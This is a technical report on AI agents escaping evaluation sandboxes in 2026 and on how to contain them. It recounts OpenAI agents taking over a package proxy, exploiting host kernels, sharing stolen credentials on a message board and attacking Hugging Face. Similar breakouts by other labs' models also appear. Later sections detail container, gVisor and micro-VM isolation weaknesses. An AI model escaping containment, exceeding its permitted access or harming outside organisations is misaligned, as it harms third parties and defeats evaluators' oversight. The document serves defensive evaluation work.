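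Anthropic's review measured the rate of a narrower event, break-ins at real organisations, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,200 independent runs would have about a 5% chance of including a break-in, and it would take about 28,000 runs to reach 70%. That many runs is realistic, since METR puts OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments in July at tens of thousands of agents.

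The six runs probably understate how often models found the opening, because a model could reach the internet without doing harm there. Four of the six involved the exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real one, so the rate for that exercise was presumably far above the average. An evaluator who looks only at the average could conclude that a badly built exercise is safe.

Changing the model's instructions can lower p. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (standing instructions). If p fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the chance of at least one compromise in 1,200 runs would drop from 70% to about 1%. For 30,000 runs, it would still be about 26%.

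Real runs are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of one model in identical sandboxes tend to miss the same things, which lowers it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model cannot find the gap at all, and that otherwise each run has a 0.2% chance of finding it. The average chance per run is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 runs succeeds falls to about 45%.

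Shared notes have the opposite effect. Independent runs with a 0.1% chance each would produce 1.2 discoveries on average, and the rest would fail as ordinary test runs do. On OpenAI's message board, every agent that read about a discovery could use it, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that share notes can also combine partial discoveries. If one finds a credential and another finds a route on which it works, they can get in together, even though both runs count as failures in the formula.

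A fresh container doesn't make a run independent if the services around it keep what earlier runs left there, including their notes. METR's records show that more sets of agents, launched on 10 and 11 July, joined a board that was already busy. On 19 July, agents from a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache. AISI's agents reused accounts left by their predecessors. OpenAI's research model had probably also carried the idea over from its training.

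A weak control can look strong, as a small example in OpenAI's event log shows. On 6 July, less than 12 hours after the rebuilt package server came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. An agent succeeded 35 hours later. Three failures are little evidence of how a server will hold up against thousands of agents, though they would reassure most testers.

### How quickly attackers find open services

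Human intruders also look for services that run code. Marimo is an open-source notebook in which researchers write and run Python in a web browser. On 8 April 2026 its developers disclosed CVE-2026-39987, a vulnerability rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Marimo checked logins on its other connections but not on those to its built-in terminal, so anyone who could reach a notebook over the network could run commands on the machine hosting it.

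Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) gives the best account of what followed. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, set up honeypots (bait servers) with the vulnerable version and realistic fake credentials. The first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure. The intruder, who seemed to be typing by hand, later returned and took the fake cloud keys from a settings file in less than three minutes. Another 125 network addresses probed the honeypots in the first 12 hours without breaking in.

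Sysdig reports that no exploit code was public at that point and that the intruder worked from the advisory's description. Endor Labs, another security company, describes an advisory that contains a complete demonstration of the attack, which the developers may have added later. Either way, administrators had less than half a day to update before someone exploited the flaw.

CipherWatch's *Marimo AI Notebook RCE CVE-2026-39987 Exploited at Scale* (2026) reports that Sysdig recorded 662 exploitation events between 11 and 14 April, and that some intruders installed malware. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April (GCVE, 2026). On 10 May, Sysdig observed an intrusion in which a language model directed the steps after the break-in. The intruder took two cloud credentials from an exposed notebook, used them to get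 a login key from the victim's store of secrets, and copied the full contents of an internal database in under two minutes. Two months later, intruders broke into Hugging Face's workers through a different flaw, but they also began with the credentials on the first machine.

These figures measure attackers' interest, not the number of open servers. Honeypots are deliberately exposed, so the 662 events don't indicate how many real notebooks were exposed. Tanto Security's count of more than 300 self-hosted Judge0 copies on the public internet comes closer to measuring exposure, but it dates from 2024 and covers one product.

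Obscurity gave Marimo little protection. It has about 20,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, compared with 145,000 for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Langflow also had a flaw in 2026, which Sysdig says attackers exploited within 20 hours. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock project, which tracks more than 83,000 vulnerabilities and reports that the median time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen from 771 days in 2018 to hours. Little more than a day after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, they were sharing instructions for exploiting a stranger's CyberGym server, which is more obscure than either tool.

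### Host, customer, maintainer or laboratory

Hugging Face cleared the host early, in a revised account quoted by Fortune (2026). Lowenstein Sandler also traces the exposure to the customer, and points out that a company's careful rules for its own agents do not protect it from an agent that comes through somebody else's endpoint. The firm therefore advises companies to ask their hosts whether the contract requires notice when an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform reaches them. The unnamed customer has taken no public part in the dispute.

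The Berkeley group has a good defence over the server because the customer added the open route, as Anzenna also notes. But the group's benchmark, ExploitGym, did contribute impossible tasks, which OpenAI lists first in the "rare and unexpected confluence of events" it blames for the agents' behaviour. Before giving agents such large budgets, however, OpenAI could have looked for tasks that no model had ever solved.

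Most outside criticism has focused on OpenAI. In Business Standard, Sanjay Beri, chief executive of the security company Netskope, says that researchers who study malware don't let it run unrestricted, and asks why OpenAI's agent was not in a proper sandbox. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction under the Act. But Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff meant the agents to stay contained. Much of the Act depends on intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when no person chose the target.

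In August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over what his office calls OpenAI's complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. His office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

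IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in the complaint. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community, and argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Whether the penalty is significant would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000.

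CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack only one of 80 known incidents. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards, and its continuing cooperation with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

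Like OpenAI's models, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations, and a government institute's test had a similar failure. But Anthropic did not know that Irregular's network was open, whereas OpenAI's staff knew from an alert on 27 June that agents were using the package server to communicate and to move through the network. That alert is probably the state's best evidence that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI also concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

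OpenAI's best defence is that its staff did not know about the flaw the agents used on 8 July. But the server had no limit on outbound traffic, which weakens this defence because a limit would have worked even if nobody knew about the flaw. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK described the complaint in November.

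## Isolating code from its host: containers, user-space kernels and micro-VMs

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a host machine through a flaw in the Linux kernel, which their container shared with that machine. Other sandbox designs separate the code further from the host's kernel. A program must make system calls to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a mistake in how the kernel handles one of them can give a hostile program control of the machine. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles these calls directly. A user-space kernel such as gVisor handles most of them itself, and a micro-VM has its own kernel.

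### Ordinary containers

A container is a set of ordinary host processes that Linux restricts in several ways. Namespaces give the processes their own view of files, running programs and network connections, so code inside normally cannot name a host file. Control groups, or cgroups, limit the processes' processor time and memory. A system-call filter, seccomp, rejects certain calls before the kernel acts on them. The container engine, the software that creates and manages containers (often Docker), also withholds some of the administrator's powers, which Linux divides into units called capabilities.

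When a program in a container opens a file, the filter lets the call through. The host's kernel then looks up the name in the container's own file tree, checks permissions and reads the data. Code can escape through flaws in any part of that kernel that the filter leaves open, or in the software that starts containers, such as the 2025 flaws in runc. It can also escape without a flaw if a setting gives the container too much access. UT Austin's *OS isolation*, a set of course slides about running untrusted programs, lists "Running code inside Docker makes it safe by default" as a common misunderstanding.

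A container may run without a system-call filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products in May 2026, each with its default settings on the same server. They found no system-call filter on the processes in Daytona's container. Code inside it could also read the host's exact kernel version, which helps an intruder choose which published exploits to try.

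Containers have the least overhead. No second kernel has to boot, nothing translates the program's system calls, and almost any Linux software works, including software that uses GPUs. But containers on a busy machine slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) reports an experiment in which a memory-intensive program ran for 80 minutes while seven others started beside it, one every ten minutes. In ordinary containers, performance fell as the load rose because the containers shared the kernel's memory management. If each evaluation task has a time limit, scores may therefore be lower on a crowded server.

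Also, a program in an ordinary container usually can't start containers of its own without extra privileges, and evaluators who grant those privileges often remove the outer container's isolation.

### gVisor

Google developed gVisor and uses it mainly in its managed Kubernetes service, but anyone can install it. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two main parts, the Sentry and the Gofer. The Sentry is an ordinary process that intercepts the program's system calls and reimplements much of the Linux kernel. The Gofer handles files on the Sentry's behalf. When a program opens a file, the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, which obtains the file from the host. The Sentry is written mostly in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits.

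An exploit written for the host's kernel reaches gVisor's substitute kernel, the Sentry, instead. To escape, code would normally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit a flaw in the host's kernel using only the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 permitted calls. The Sentry also blocks some kernel features that have a history of exploits, such as io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data.

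gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files that it gets from the host. Two sandboxes that use the same file may share one copy in the host's memory, and *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* studies how information can leak between them this way. This matters more to a hosting company with many customers than to an evaluator who runs one model on their own server.

A gVisor sandbox starts in tens of milliseconds, according to the documentation for Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines. It needs neither root on the host nor hardware support for virtual machines, so it can run inside containers that an organisation already rents.

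The overhead comes later and depends on the workload. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer. This hardly affected the agents, which spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model response. A benchmark in which agents compile large projects reads far more files, so gVisor would probably slow it noticeably. Memory-intensive programs also ran slower in the *Locked In, Leaked Out* tests, because gVisor translates memory addresses twice.

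METR runs its evaluations on a platform called Hawk, and METR's *Isolation Levels* describes what stops working there under each isolation design. Hawk can run sandboxes in gVisor or two kinds of micro-VM, but none of them can use a GPU. For gVisor, this limit comes from Hawk, because Google Cloud's *Harden workload isolation with GKE Sandbox* lists several NVIDIA GPUs, from the T4 to the H100, that work with gVisor on Google's service.

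gVisor also restricts low-level network operations. Modal's sandboxes run on gVisor, according to Meridian Labs, so Inspect's plugin for Modal rejects any task made up of several cooperating containers. Programs that build their own sandbox, such as the Chromium browser, do work in Hawk's gVisor sandboxes, because the namespaces they create belong to gVisor, not the host.

METR warns that gVisor can look less secure than it is. A kernel control that an ordinary container locks may appear writable inside gVisor, although writing to it never affects the host. A test of breakout ability should therefore score whether the model reached the host and ignore interfaces that only look dangerous.

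### Micro-VMs

A micro-VM uses the processor's built-in support for virtual machines. A program's system calls go to a separate guest kernel inside the VM. When the guest kernel needs the disk or network, it uses virtual devices provided by a virtual machine monitor, a process on the host. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, is one such monitor. Kata Containers packages micro-VMs so that ordinary container tools can manage them.

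To escape a micro-VM, code would usually have to take over the guest kernel, then exploit the monitor and get past the monitor's system-call filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count 55 calls that Firecracker's filter allows. *SideKernel* (2026) argues for micro-VMs on the grounds that code inside them cannot reach the host's kernel. This slightly overstates their protection, because KVM is part of that kernel, and the zero-day that Vercel confirmed in October 2026 was in KVM.

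Unlike gVisor, a micro-VM must boot a guest kernel and set aside memory for it. In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, programs in Firecracker ran slowly while the VM obtained its memory, but were unaffected by their neighbours after that. This stability is useful for timed tests, as long as evaluators start timing after the slow period.

On Hawk, the first Kata sandbox with a large image can take a few minutes to start on a new machine, because the image has to be copied to the VM's disk. Later ones start normally. METR also measured how fast a shell loop on half a processor could start programs one after another. It started about 35 a second on Kata's most restricted network setting and about 410 on the open one. Both settings use the same VM, but on the restricted one Hawk records each program before letting it run, and this monitoring causes most of the delay. With 64 loops running at once, the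 two settings were equally fast.

Micro-VMs also break some software:

- Hawk's VMs don't run 32-bit programs by default, which can rule out older hacking exercises.
- Kata sandboxes on Hawk support only x86-64 processors, and a VM that moves more than about 8 gigabytes of data over its lifetime is shut down.
- Tools that build their own sandbox fail in Hawk's Nitro Sandboxes, which are micro-VMs on AWS's virtualisation system. One of these tools is bubblewrap. OpenAI's Codex uses bubblewrap on Linux, according to Vaughan (2026), in *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown*, so evaluators who run Codex there probably have to switch off its built-in protection or choose gVisor.

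A task that needs its own virtual machine, such as ExploitGym's kernel tasks, can run inside a micro-VM only if the host lets the guest use virtualisation, which gives hostile code another interface to attack. In the five-product comparison, code inside arrakis, a micro-VM product, could reach this interface by default.

The boundary also protects only what is outside it. *Tide* (2026) describes how each micro-VM on a hosted agent platform contains the agent program, the files it works on and the tools it starts. This protects the host and other customers, but the agent program and any key it holds are inside the micro-VM with the code that the model writes.

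### Measured exposure in five products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran two simple workloads a hundred times in each product and recorded which system calls reached the host. One workload printed text and the other loaded Python data-analysis libraries. The last two columns of the table come from Vaughan's summary of the study.

| Product | Design | Different calls to the host | Calls the filter allows | Host details visible inside | Escape flaws published, May 2024 to May 2026 |
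|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Micro-VM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 to 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size not measured | 1 | 1 |
| E2B | Micro-VM (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox | Micro-VM (libkrun) | 22 to 25 | No filter | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33 to 41 | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 57 to 62 | No filter | 10 | 4 |

The third column shows only the host kernel calls that harmless programs used, and a hostile program can try others. Without a filter, code in Daytona's container could try any call the host's kernel offers, so 62 greatly understates its exposure. For gVisor and Firecracker, the filter sets an upper limit on the host calls available.

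The number of published flaws is a weaker guide to security. Nobody has published a study of libkrun's security, and its developers run no public programme of automated bug-finding, so it may have no published flaws only because few people have looked for them. gVisor's developers tend to fix flaws quietly, and in the cases the study found, public identifiers came 165 to 458 days after the fixes.

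Vaughan also counts how many of seven standard hardening measures each product applies by default, and rates gVisor, with four, above microsandbox, with none. Andronchik and Lokhmakov advise against ranking the designs this way. These measures are gVisor's main defence, whereas in a micro-VM they supplement the virtual machine.

The software's age may matter as much as its design. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc generally release a fix on the day they disclose a flaw. But E2B's self-hosted software had installed the same version of Firecracker by default for 399 days, and arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days. The researchers could not determine which version of Firecracker E2B's cloud service runs.

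They did not attack the products. They assumed a single operator running untrusted code on their own machines and excluded attacks by one customer on another, so the results are more useful to evaluators who host their own sandboxes than to those choosing between cloud services. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that frontier models reliably escaped containers with common misconfigurations, and that the strongest soon escaped from every container in the test at least once. However, the researchers had put a known weakness in each container.

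### What evaluation tools and hosts use

| Tool or host | Default design | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Docker containers | Kubernetes, full virtual machines, Modal, Daytona and others, through add-on packages |
| METR's Hawk | Usually ordinary containers on Kubernetes | gVisor, Kata or Nitro micro-VMs |
| CyberGym and ExploitGym, as published | Containers | A virtual machine for each target kernel in ExploitGym |
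| Modal | gVisor | |
| E2B | Firecracker micro-VMs | |
| Daytona, self-hosted | Containers started by runc | |
| Docker's sandboxes for coding agents | Micro-VMs | |

Most evaluators encounter Inspect's default sandbox configuration. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that if a task has no configuration of its own, Inspect creates a container with no network access. A task author's configuration replaces the default completely, so the container has internet access unless the author disables it. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features it needs, but not that security updates for Docker, runc or the host's kernel are installed.

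Inspect also has a "local" option, which runs the model's commands with no sandbox. Hawk rejects it at every isolation level because the commands could access the evaluation process's credentials and files.

Kubernetes can start ordinary containers, gVisor sandboxes or micro-VMs, so knowing that a system uses Kubernetes tells you little about its isolation. Installing gVisor on a Hawk cluster does not automatically apply it to the containers that task authors define. Hawk's "strict" level uses gVisor or a Nitro Sandbox and does not start the task if neither is available. An evaluator can still allow a GPU at this level, but the part of the task that uses it then runs in an ordinary container.

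Cloud sandboxes free evaluators from maintaining any of this, but with some loss of compatibility. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, the Inspect process stays on the evaluator's machine while each task runs on Modal or Daytona. Unlike Modal, Daytona supports tasks with several containers, by running Docker inside its sandbox.

Codex uses a sandbox lighter than a container. According to OpenAI, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and any programs the command launches inherit them. On Linux, this relies on seccomp and bubblewrap. The sandbox protects a developer's files from an agent's mistakes with little overhead, but the commands still use the host's kernel, so it is too weak to be the only barrier in a hacking test.

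Marchand and colleagues observe that much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker for speed and compatibility, while large hosting companies tend to use micro-VMs or gVisor. They advise developers to treat plain Docker as insufficient by default, and cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Their own benchmark, in which a model tries to escape a container, also runs that container inside a virtual machine, so a model that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine.

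During development, models twice logged into the virtual machine with its default credentials instead of exploiting the intended weakness. The researchers replaced the default keys and disabled password logins.

### Settings that undo isolation

Privileged mode gives a container nearly all of root's powers and access to the host's devices, including its disk. Judge0 ran its worker in this mode. Evaluators are tempted to use it when a task has to start containers or change kernel settings. Running the privileged container inside a micro-VM limits the damage, because the container then controls only the guest kernel.

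Mounting the container engine's socket in a container is about as dangerous, even though the container may look unprivileged. Programs send instructions to the engine through this socket, and the engine normally runs as root. Code that can use the socket can therefore make the engine start a new container with access to the whole host.

Marchand and colleagues recount a case from OpenAI's 2024 documentation of its o1 model. While working on a capture-the-flag exercise, the model found that Docker's control interface on the evaluation host was open to the network, with no restriction on who could reach it. The model used the interface to start containers and read protected files. Evaluators who need several containers can have the harness start them side by side, as Inspect does, so the model never needs access to the Docker engine. Docker documents that its own sandboxes for coding agents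 run in micro-VMs that cannot contact the host's engine.

A mounted host folder gives code in a container direct access to part of the host's disk. If the folder is writable, an agent can affect later runs without exploiting any flaw. UK AISI gives the example of an agent that rewrites a task's configuration file so that the next sandbox gets more privileges. An agent could also leave a symbolic link that makes a later mount expose files the evaluator never meant to share.

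Inspect therefore blocks writable host mounts unless the task's configuration explicitly allows them. It permits read-only mounts only if Docker and the kernel are recent enough and the container lacks the privileges to make the mounts writable. UK AISI warns that these checks cover only mounts, so a privileged container or an exposed socket can still let an agent reach the host.

Running as root matters less than these settings but makes them more dangerous. Unless the engine maps root inside the container to an ordinary account, it is the same account as root on the host, with fewer capabilities and a narrower view of the system, so code that escapes may immediately have full control of the host. Running the code under an ordinary account adds a useful barrier, but UK AISI warns evaluators not to depend on it, since a capable model may become root inside its container. METR's strict level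 lets the agent be root with only six capabilities and relies on the separate kernel to protect the host. In a GPU container, which has no separate kernel, those six capabilities apply to the host's kernel.

METR blocks dangerous settings through Kubernetes admission control, which a task cannot bypass. Hawk's code also rejects bad configurations early to give authors a clear error, but METR assumes that hostile task code could bypass that step. Admission control rejects privileged containers, host mounts, and any configuration field that METR has not reviewed, including fields added in future versions of Kubernetes. This can break tasks after an update, and METR's instructions tell maintainers to test for that, but it prevents a new feature from creating a vulnerability before someone has reviewed it.

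### A scale for grading sandboxes

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, the community project from March 2026 that TechRadar's writer tried to apply to OpenAI, grades more than isolation from the host. georgebuilds's *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* lists seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and another from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can adjust it. The examples below come from the project's scoring guide, reproduced in aliathiullah's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

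| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Full network access |
| 1 | Cooperative: the code can ignore the restriction | A proxy setting that programs may bypass |
| 2 | Software outside the code's control enforces it, but an operator can change it | A container with namespaces and cgroups |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session | A container with a system-call filter, or gVisor |
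| 4 | Structural: the thing to attack is absent from the sandbox | A micro-VM, or a sandbox with no network device |

E2B scores 4 for compute isolation and 2 for its network. It scores 1 for credentials because code in the sandbox can read secrets in the environment variables. It has no score for control over actions. georgebuilds thinks the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, because it came from the Modal container even though the container's isolation held.

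The scale is coarse where the designs differ most. A filtered container and gVisor both get 3 for compute isolation, although the host's kernel still handles the container's permitted calls directly. A micro-VM gets 4 whether its operator updated it yesterday or over a year ago. The term "structural" is also misleading because it suggests that nothing is left to attack, and the KVM flaw showed otherwise.

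The project rates a combination of products by taking the highest score at each layer. This works only if every product applies to the same code. A credential proxy that protects one program does not protect another program that receives its key directly. The guide accounts for part of this problem by not letting a control enforced inside the sandbox score higher than the sandbox's own isolation, since code that escapes the sandbox also escapes the control.

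Version 1.0 is still awaiting community review. According to its guide, scores based only on documentation and source code are preliminary and do not replace a security audit. TechRadar points out that the scale also has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down the run or replacing stolen credentials, and that its logging layer measures whether records exist and how hard they are to falsify, but not how soon a person sees an alert. Hugging Face's monitoring could have scored well on that layer during the July intrusion.

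## Limiting what isolated code can reach

Most of the damage in 2026 came through permitted connections and credentials left within reach, so a stronger barrier between the code and its host would have changed little. OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes, but this did not give them internet access, which they got on 9 July through the package proxy. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* treats isolation as three separate choices: which tools a model may use, how well the host is protected, and what the model can contact over the network. Moving from a container to a micro-VM improves only host protection.

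### Denying traffic by default

A default-deny firewall drops every new connection from the sandbox unless a specific rule permits it. An evaluator can also give the sandbox no network at all. If a task needs several machines, such as an attacker and a target, UK AISI suggests an internal network that lets the containers contact each other and nothing else, so most practice networks don't need internet access.

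Network rules have to cover internal addresses as well as public ones. The allowlist in Hugging Face's dataset loader kept agents from reaching the metadata service, but no network rule blocked it, so agents could reach it once they could run their own commands on a worker.

Evaluators who need an outside service add it to an allowlist. To find out how much this permits, they can list the allowed services, add everything those services can contact, and repeat until the list stops growing. With OpenAI's package proxy, the first round would have added the whole internet. GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet. In practice, the service needs its own login, timely updates and outbound limits.

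An allowlist entry can also be too broad. According to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026), an overly permissive allowlist was the control that failed when a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI went beyond its cybersecurity test. Sites that accept uploads from anyone are especially risky to allow, because an agent can download a file that someone else prepared or upload one for another agent.

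A request to an approved domain name may still end up somewhere else. The approved site can redirect the request, and the domain's owner can point the name at a different machine, including one inside the evaluator's network. Straiker, an AI-security company, therefore says the destination should stay the same after name lookups and redirects, which requires checking the address again at each step.

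OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the Codex documentation, advises developers to restrict request methods (the kinds of request, such as reading a page or submitting data) as well as domains. OpenAI's agents could not have set up their relay on Hugging Face in May if WebCache had passed on only read requests. But a page's address can carry data, and in July agents that could only load pages still sent information out. Restricting methods is therefore useful when combined with a short list of allowed destinations, but it is a poor substitute for that list.

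OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for its own staff's use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This suits a programmer at the keyboard. In an evaluation with thousands of unattended runs, nobody is there to give approval, so the system should refuse unfamiliar destinations.

### Installing packages before the run

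Evaluators can avoid a live package proxy by installing everything first and then cutting off network access. Codex's cloud service takes this approach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup scripts can use the network to install what the developer has specified, and the agent then works offline by default. The service also removes configured secrets before the agent starts. In OpenAI's hosted containers for developers, the agent does not start if a setup command fails, so a developer can use one to check that every package is present.

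Inspect has an option for machines with no connection to an image registry. With this option on, Inspect checks at startup that all the container images exist locally and reports an error before any task begins if one is missing. Some installations of Inspect download helper programs the first time they need them, so evaluators have to fetch those in advance too.

Researchers lose some flexibility when a sandbox has no internet access. In the GraphicsMagick task, GPT-4.1 installed a missing tool partway through its run. Without internet access, it would have had to write a substitute or give up. An evaluator can reduce this problem by putting a read-only copy of many common packages inside the sandbox. The copy goes out of date, but it has no internet connection to exploit, and agents cannot use it to leave each other notes.

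The setup phase has its own risk because it runs code while the network is open. If the setup script is in a folder that agents can write to, an agent can edit the script, and the next run will execute the agent's code with internet access. Setup files therefore need to come from somewhere the agents cannot change.

### Two layers that fail separately

Anthropic concedes that before its July incidents it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A second layer helps only if it keeps working when the first fails. Suppose agents have a 1% chance of getting past each of two layers. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past both is 0.01%. But if one administrator account controls both, an agent that steals the account can get past both, so the second layer adds almost nothing.

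In OpenAI's 19 July incident, for example, agents that had become administrators of a cluster created new public entry points to it. They would probably have controlled a firewall managed from that cluster too. OpenAI now applies separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster's infrastructure, and says it designed them so that a compromised workload or service cannot change its own network boundary.

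Straiker goes further and recommends running the system that starts, watches and stops evaluations on dedicated hardware or an independently managed service. This is expensive for a university group. A cheaper option is to configure the outer firewall from a separate cloud account whose credentials never enter the evaluation environment.

### Keeping credentials away from the code

A harness that runs outside the sandbox, such as Inspect, can keep its API key away from the model's code, but this protection can fail in two ways. UK AISI points out that setting up a sandbox does not automatically move a task's tools into it. If a task's tool or scorer executes the model's output directly, the output runs on the evaluator's machine, where the API key is. Output from sandboxed commands also returns to the harness, and AISI is considering how to defend against agents that craft this output to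 attack Inspect's own code. A harness should treat all returned output as text and limit its size. Inspect limits a command's output to 10 megabytes by default.

Code in the sandbox may still need a service that requires a credential. OpenAI advises developers who run agents in their own environments to route such requests through a credential broker, which works like the proxy that Tailscale recommends. The environment then holds only one key, which authorises only connections to OpenAI. OpenAI warns that code written by an agent can read environment variables, where Hugging Face's workers kept their passwords.

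A broker prevents code from stealing a credential, but the code can still misuse the credential during the run. If Hugging Face's workers had used a broker, agents could not have posted a worker's credential on their message board and used it from other machines. An agent that controlled a worker could still have requested private datasets through the broker, unless the broker released only the dataset that the worker was supposed to process.

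Giving each run its own token lets investigators trace requests to one agent, which OpenAI's shared login for Artifactory prevented. A leaked token also stops working when the run ends. But the July agents posted Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after a worker first disclosed them, so a token that lasted an hour would still have been valid. Long tasks make this worse, and the Irregular runs that went wrong each involved at least 10 hours of work. A short-lived token that the harness renews from outside the sandbox is better than one that lasts for the whole run, and a token that works only from the sandbox's own network address is better still.

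### Checking that the network is closed

Anthropic believes that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the open connection in Irregular's networks sooner. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* lists four boundaries to test:

- the public internet
- private addresses and the metadata service
- approved proxies for packages and APIs
- credentials

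A test of the sandbox's network restrictions should confirm that forbidden routes fail and approved ones still work. A single failed request is weak evidence that a route is blocked, because the site may be down or the test program may be missing from the container.

OpenAI observes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The harness should therefore run the test, which takes seconds, from inside the sandbox before each evaluation and block the evaluation if the test fails.

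A connection test checks only the routes its author thought of, so the supervised escape attempt that Anthropic asks for is a useful addition. Anthropic wants the attempt to run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to be long, because a benchmark may involve thousands of runs. Even a long attempt can miss an unknown flaw. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents left through Artifactory.

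The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA also published guidance on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) quotes their advice to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the ten voluntary practices (SI, for "super intelligence", is the agencies' term for AI). They include single-use infrastructure, a strict allowlist behind a monitored gateway, and tests of these controls by people and by AI systems. The agencies recommend using AI as a tester only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

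Evaluators should also record each run's configuration. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI tests, raises the question of whether an evaluator who discovers a fault three months later could tell which customers' runs it had affected. Anthropic had to identify the affected runs from old transcripts, and its first search missed a set of them.

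### Alarms and off switches

The US agencies suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that reveal unauthorised access, where an agent should never go. If every run has a different decoy credential, an alarm also identifies the run. In hacking tests, agents are supposed to hunt for credentials, so a decoy inside the practice network would set off false alarms and might waste the agent's time and lower its score. Evaluators should therefore put decoys outside the permitted targets, for example on the host machine or on an internal server that no task uses.

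Normal traffic to a package proxy consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so GitLab recommends alerts for long connections, bulk outgoing data, runs of requests for missing packages, and any call to an administrative function. OpenAI's agents became administrators of Artifactory on 26 June, so an alert on administrative calls could have exposed them eight days before the server failed.

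An alert is useful only if someone can stop the run. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders started stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert, and they had fully blocked new launches by the next day. A full shutdown also requires an accurate list of what is running. Shutting down the research model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, then found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

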